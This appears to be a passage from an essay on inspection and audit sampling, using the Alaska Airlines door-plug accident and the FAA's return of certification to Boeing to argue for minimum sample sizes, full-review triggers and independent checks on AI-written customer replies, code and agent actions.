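Those investigators were studying an accident in January 2024, when a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), explains that workers had opened the panel in the factory to repair some rivets, which meant removing the four bolts that held it. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever someone took apart work that an inspector had already accepted, and that record would have called for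 a new inspection. Nobody made the record, somebody closed the panel without the bolts, and no inspector looked at it. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the procedure, rather than the inspection cuts, and named weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

Neither full inspection nor a sample of recorded jobs could have caught this, because the job was not on any list. An inspector signed off the work in that area the next day, but her task was to confirm that the rivet paperwork was complete, and she did not look at the aircraft. Boeing found 62 earlier cases in which workers had opened or removed such panels, all with the correct records, but it found them by searching for those records, so it would have missed any undocumented cases.

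The removal procedure was more than 50 pages long and had a history of compliance problems going back at least ten years. It was the subject of sixteen regulatory cases between 2018 and 2023. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at the factory that built the aircraft, but cited this procedure in none of them. The NTSB doubted that the FAA's system for planning audits took proper account of earlier findings.

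### The regulator's staged handback

The FAA has since tested whether it can give some checking back to Boeing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. Boeing staff used to issue these certificates on the FAA's behalf, but the agency took over for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. According to FAA (2026), inspectors' findings about production quality over eight months were comparable in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue all the certificates for both models.

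An earlier attempt seems to have rested on much less evidence. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, says that a government watchdog criticised a 2023 plan to return the 787 certificates on the basis of three inspections. If that is right, the upper bound on the share of faulty aircraft would have been 63% even if all three inspections were clean.

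Alternating weeks is a much better test, because both sides worked on the same production lines at the same time, but it is still imprecise. The announcement gives no numbers of aircraft or faults. If Boeing built about forty 737s a month, each side would have certified roughly 160 in eight months. If 10% of those had some fault, a difference of six percentage points between Boeing's weeks and the FAA's could be due to chance, so "comparable" findings could hide a real gap. Findings would also be comparable if both sides overlooked the same things. The FAA kept its factory inspections and audits, so it has some chance of noticing if quality falls now that it no longer issues any of the certificates.

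### More output, the same reviewers

The regulator has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47, according to Associated Press' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). If Boeing builds up to the limit and the number of government inspectors stays the same, each aircraft will get about a fifth less of their time, even if nobody decides to check less.

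If the customer-service firm grows from 10,000 replies a day to 100,000 and still checks 200, the estimated error rate and its interval will look the same in the daily report. But the sampling rate drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the number of uncorrected wrong replies rises from 196 to 1,996 a day.

The smaller rate also makes small faults harder to find. If one business client's contract terms are wrong in 100 replies a day, the chance that a day's sample contains none of them rises from 13% to 82%. Reviewers will typically take five or six days instead of one to see the first of these replies, and by then about 550 will have gone out instead of 115. A fault that affects 1% of all replies is as easy to find as before, because the number of faulty replies grows with the traffic, but it now reaches 1,000 customers a day.

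This problem is harder to see in software teams that use AI to write code. Many teams require a second programmer to approve each change before it goes into the product. Suppose five reviewers each spend two hours a day on this and receive 40 changes a day, which allows 15 minutes per change. If AI tools double the number of changes, each gets seven and a half minutes, but the team's records still show that people reviewed 100% of them. If the team instead kept to 15 minutes per change and reviewed a random half, everyone would know that the other half went in unread.

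A hurried review of every change may still be better than a careful review of half. If reviewers catch 60% of a change's faults in 15 minutes and 40% in half that time, reading everything quickly catches 40% of all faults, while reading half of the changes carefully catches 30%. But the careful reviews give a better estimate of how many faults the AI tools produce, which the team needs before it lets the tools write more. The team could carefully read every change to sensitive parts, such as payments, and a random sample of the rest.

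Programmers can also let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, run commands on their computer. If the agent asks permission 100 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds, the user spends more than half an hour a day answering. Almost all of the requests are harmless, so the user learns to click without reading, or turns on automatic approval. That one setting cuts the review rate from 100% to zero, and the user's employer may never hear of it. A compromise is to keep asking about actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting files or paying money, and to have someone read a random sample of the other actions from the agent's log.

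Budgets can also shrink while the volume stays the same or grows. Suppose a tax authority receives 20 million returns a year and has 1,000 examiners who each audit 100, so it audits 0.5% of returns. If it loses a quarter of its examiners while the number of returns rises by 10%, the rate falls to about 0.34%. Taxpayers may notice and declare less, so a lower sampling rate can raise the error rate. An AI system that writes customer replies doesn't change its behaviour because people check it less, although the company that supplies it might.

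### Rules that keep checking in place

A minimum sample size stops a manager from cutting checks a little at a time. The difficulty is choosing it. A fixed minimum of 200 protects the estimated error rate, but the chance of finding a small fault depends on the sampling rate. To have a chance q of finding, within a day, a fault that affects m of N replies, reviewers have to check about

n = N × ln(1/(1 − q)) / m

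An even chance of finding a fault that affects 100 of 100,000 replies requires 693 checks, or about 35 hours. The manager and the people responsible for customers can then debate m and q, which describe how many customers a fault may reach. They should settle both values before anyone works out the cost and keep them fixed for a year. Otherwise, they will soon be choosing values to fit the budget.

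There is only modest evidence that writing down assumptions helps. Messier and colleagues gave some auditors an extra worksheet for choosing tolerable misstatement. The worksheet made their sample sizes much more consistent and slightly larger, but did not stop them from working backwards from the sample size they wanted. A legal minimum can maintain the number of checks without maintaining their quality, as happened with the 10% rule for cervical smears.

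The firm also needs a written trigger for full review, agreed while nobody is under pressure. Boeing's rule is the best evidence for one. It set a pass rate in advance, and when a sample fell short, inspectors had to go back to checking every job, even while the company was planning to remove inspectors. The rule covered one type of job instead of the whole aircraft, which kept full checking manageable. The firm cannot easily find 500 hours to read a day's 10,000 replies, but it can read all 200 Portuguese ones in ten hours. It could therefore require that after three errors in a day's sample of 50 Portuguese replies, people read every Portuguese reply before it goes out, until the error rate has been below 3% for ten days in a row.

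A trigger for returning to full review won't work if the firm no longer has enough reviewers. If Boeing had removed 900 of its 3,000 inspectors, it would have had 30% fewer people to restore full inspection. A firm should name the staff who will do the extra review and give them some of this work each month so that they know how to do it.

Someone who isn't responsible for the production budget should decide how much to check. At Boeing, the auditors who found the 93% pass rate worked in a separate department from the inspectors, and much of the pressure to restore inspections came from the regulator and the union. The FAA told the Senate subcommittee that Boeing's quality department must now assess the risk before it hands an inspection to manufacturing staff, and that a second person must approve the decision. The agency was satisfied with this change but acknowledged that people who inspect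 their own work, as some Boeing staff still did in 2024, appear to have a conflict of interest.

Outside inspection appears to have helped raise sample sizes across the auditing profession. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB, which inspects the work of American auditors. In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover found that sample sizes afterwards were significantly larger than in earlier research, even though accounting errors had become rarer and smaller. Auditors had also become better at evaluating errors. Christensen and colleagues point out that the law also made audits of companies' internal controls mandatory, so inspection may not explain all of the change.

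An outside checker can still fail if the people it checks know when it is coming. Cantwell complained that the FAA had to give 50 days' notice of its main audits of a manufacturer's quality system. According to the Senate memorandum, the usual notice for other routine audits is one to two weeks. After the door-plug accident, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks at the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, having given Boeing some 48 hours' notice. They alleged 97 violations by Boeing, while FAA inspectors had recorded 68 in a whole year at its 737 factory. The larger team and the recent accident probably explain part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't prove that short notice works better. But short notice costs nothing to try, and the firm can give its AI supplier no notice at all.

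Finally, reports should give the sample size and the upper bound beside the number of errors found. This would have exposed the manager who cut his sample from 200 to 25, because the upper bound rises from 4.5% to 11.3% even as the errors found drop to zero. The upper bound barely changes as traffic grows, so reports should also convert it into a number of replies. The larger firm's report would read: "200 of 100,000 replies checked, 4 wrong and corrected, up to 4,500 wrong replies sent." If the firm cut its sample to 50 and found one error, the last figure would be 9,100.
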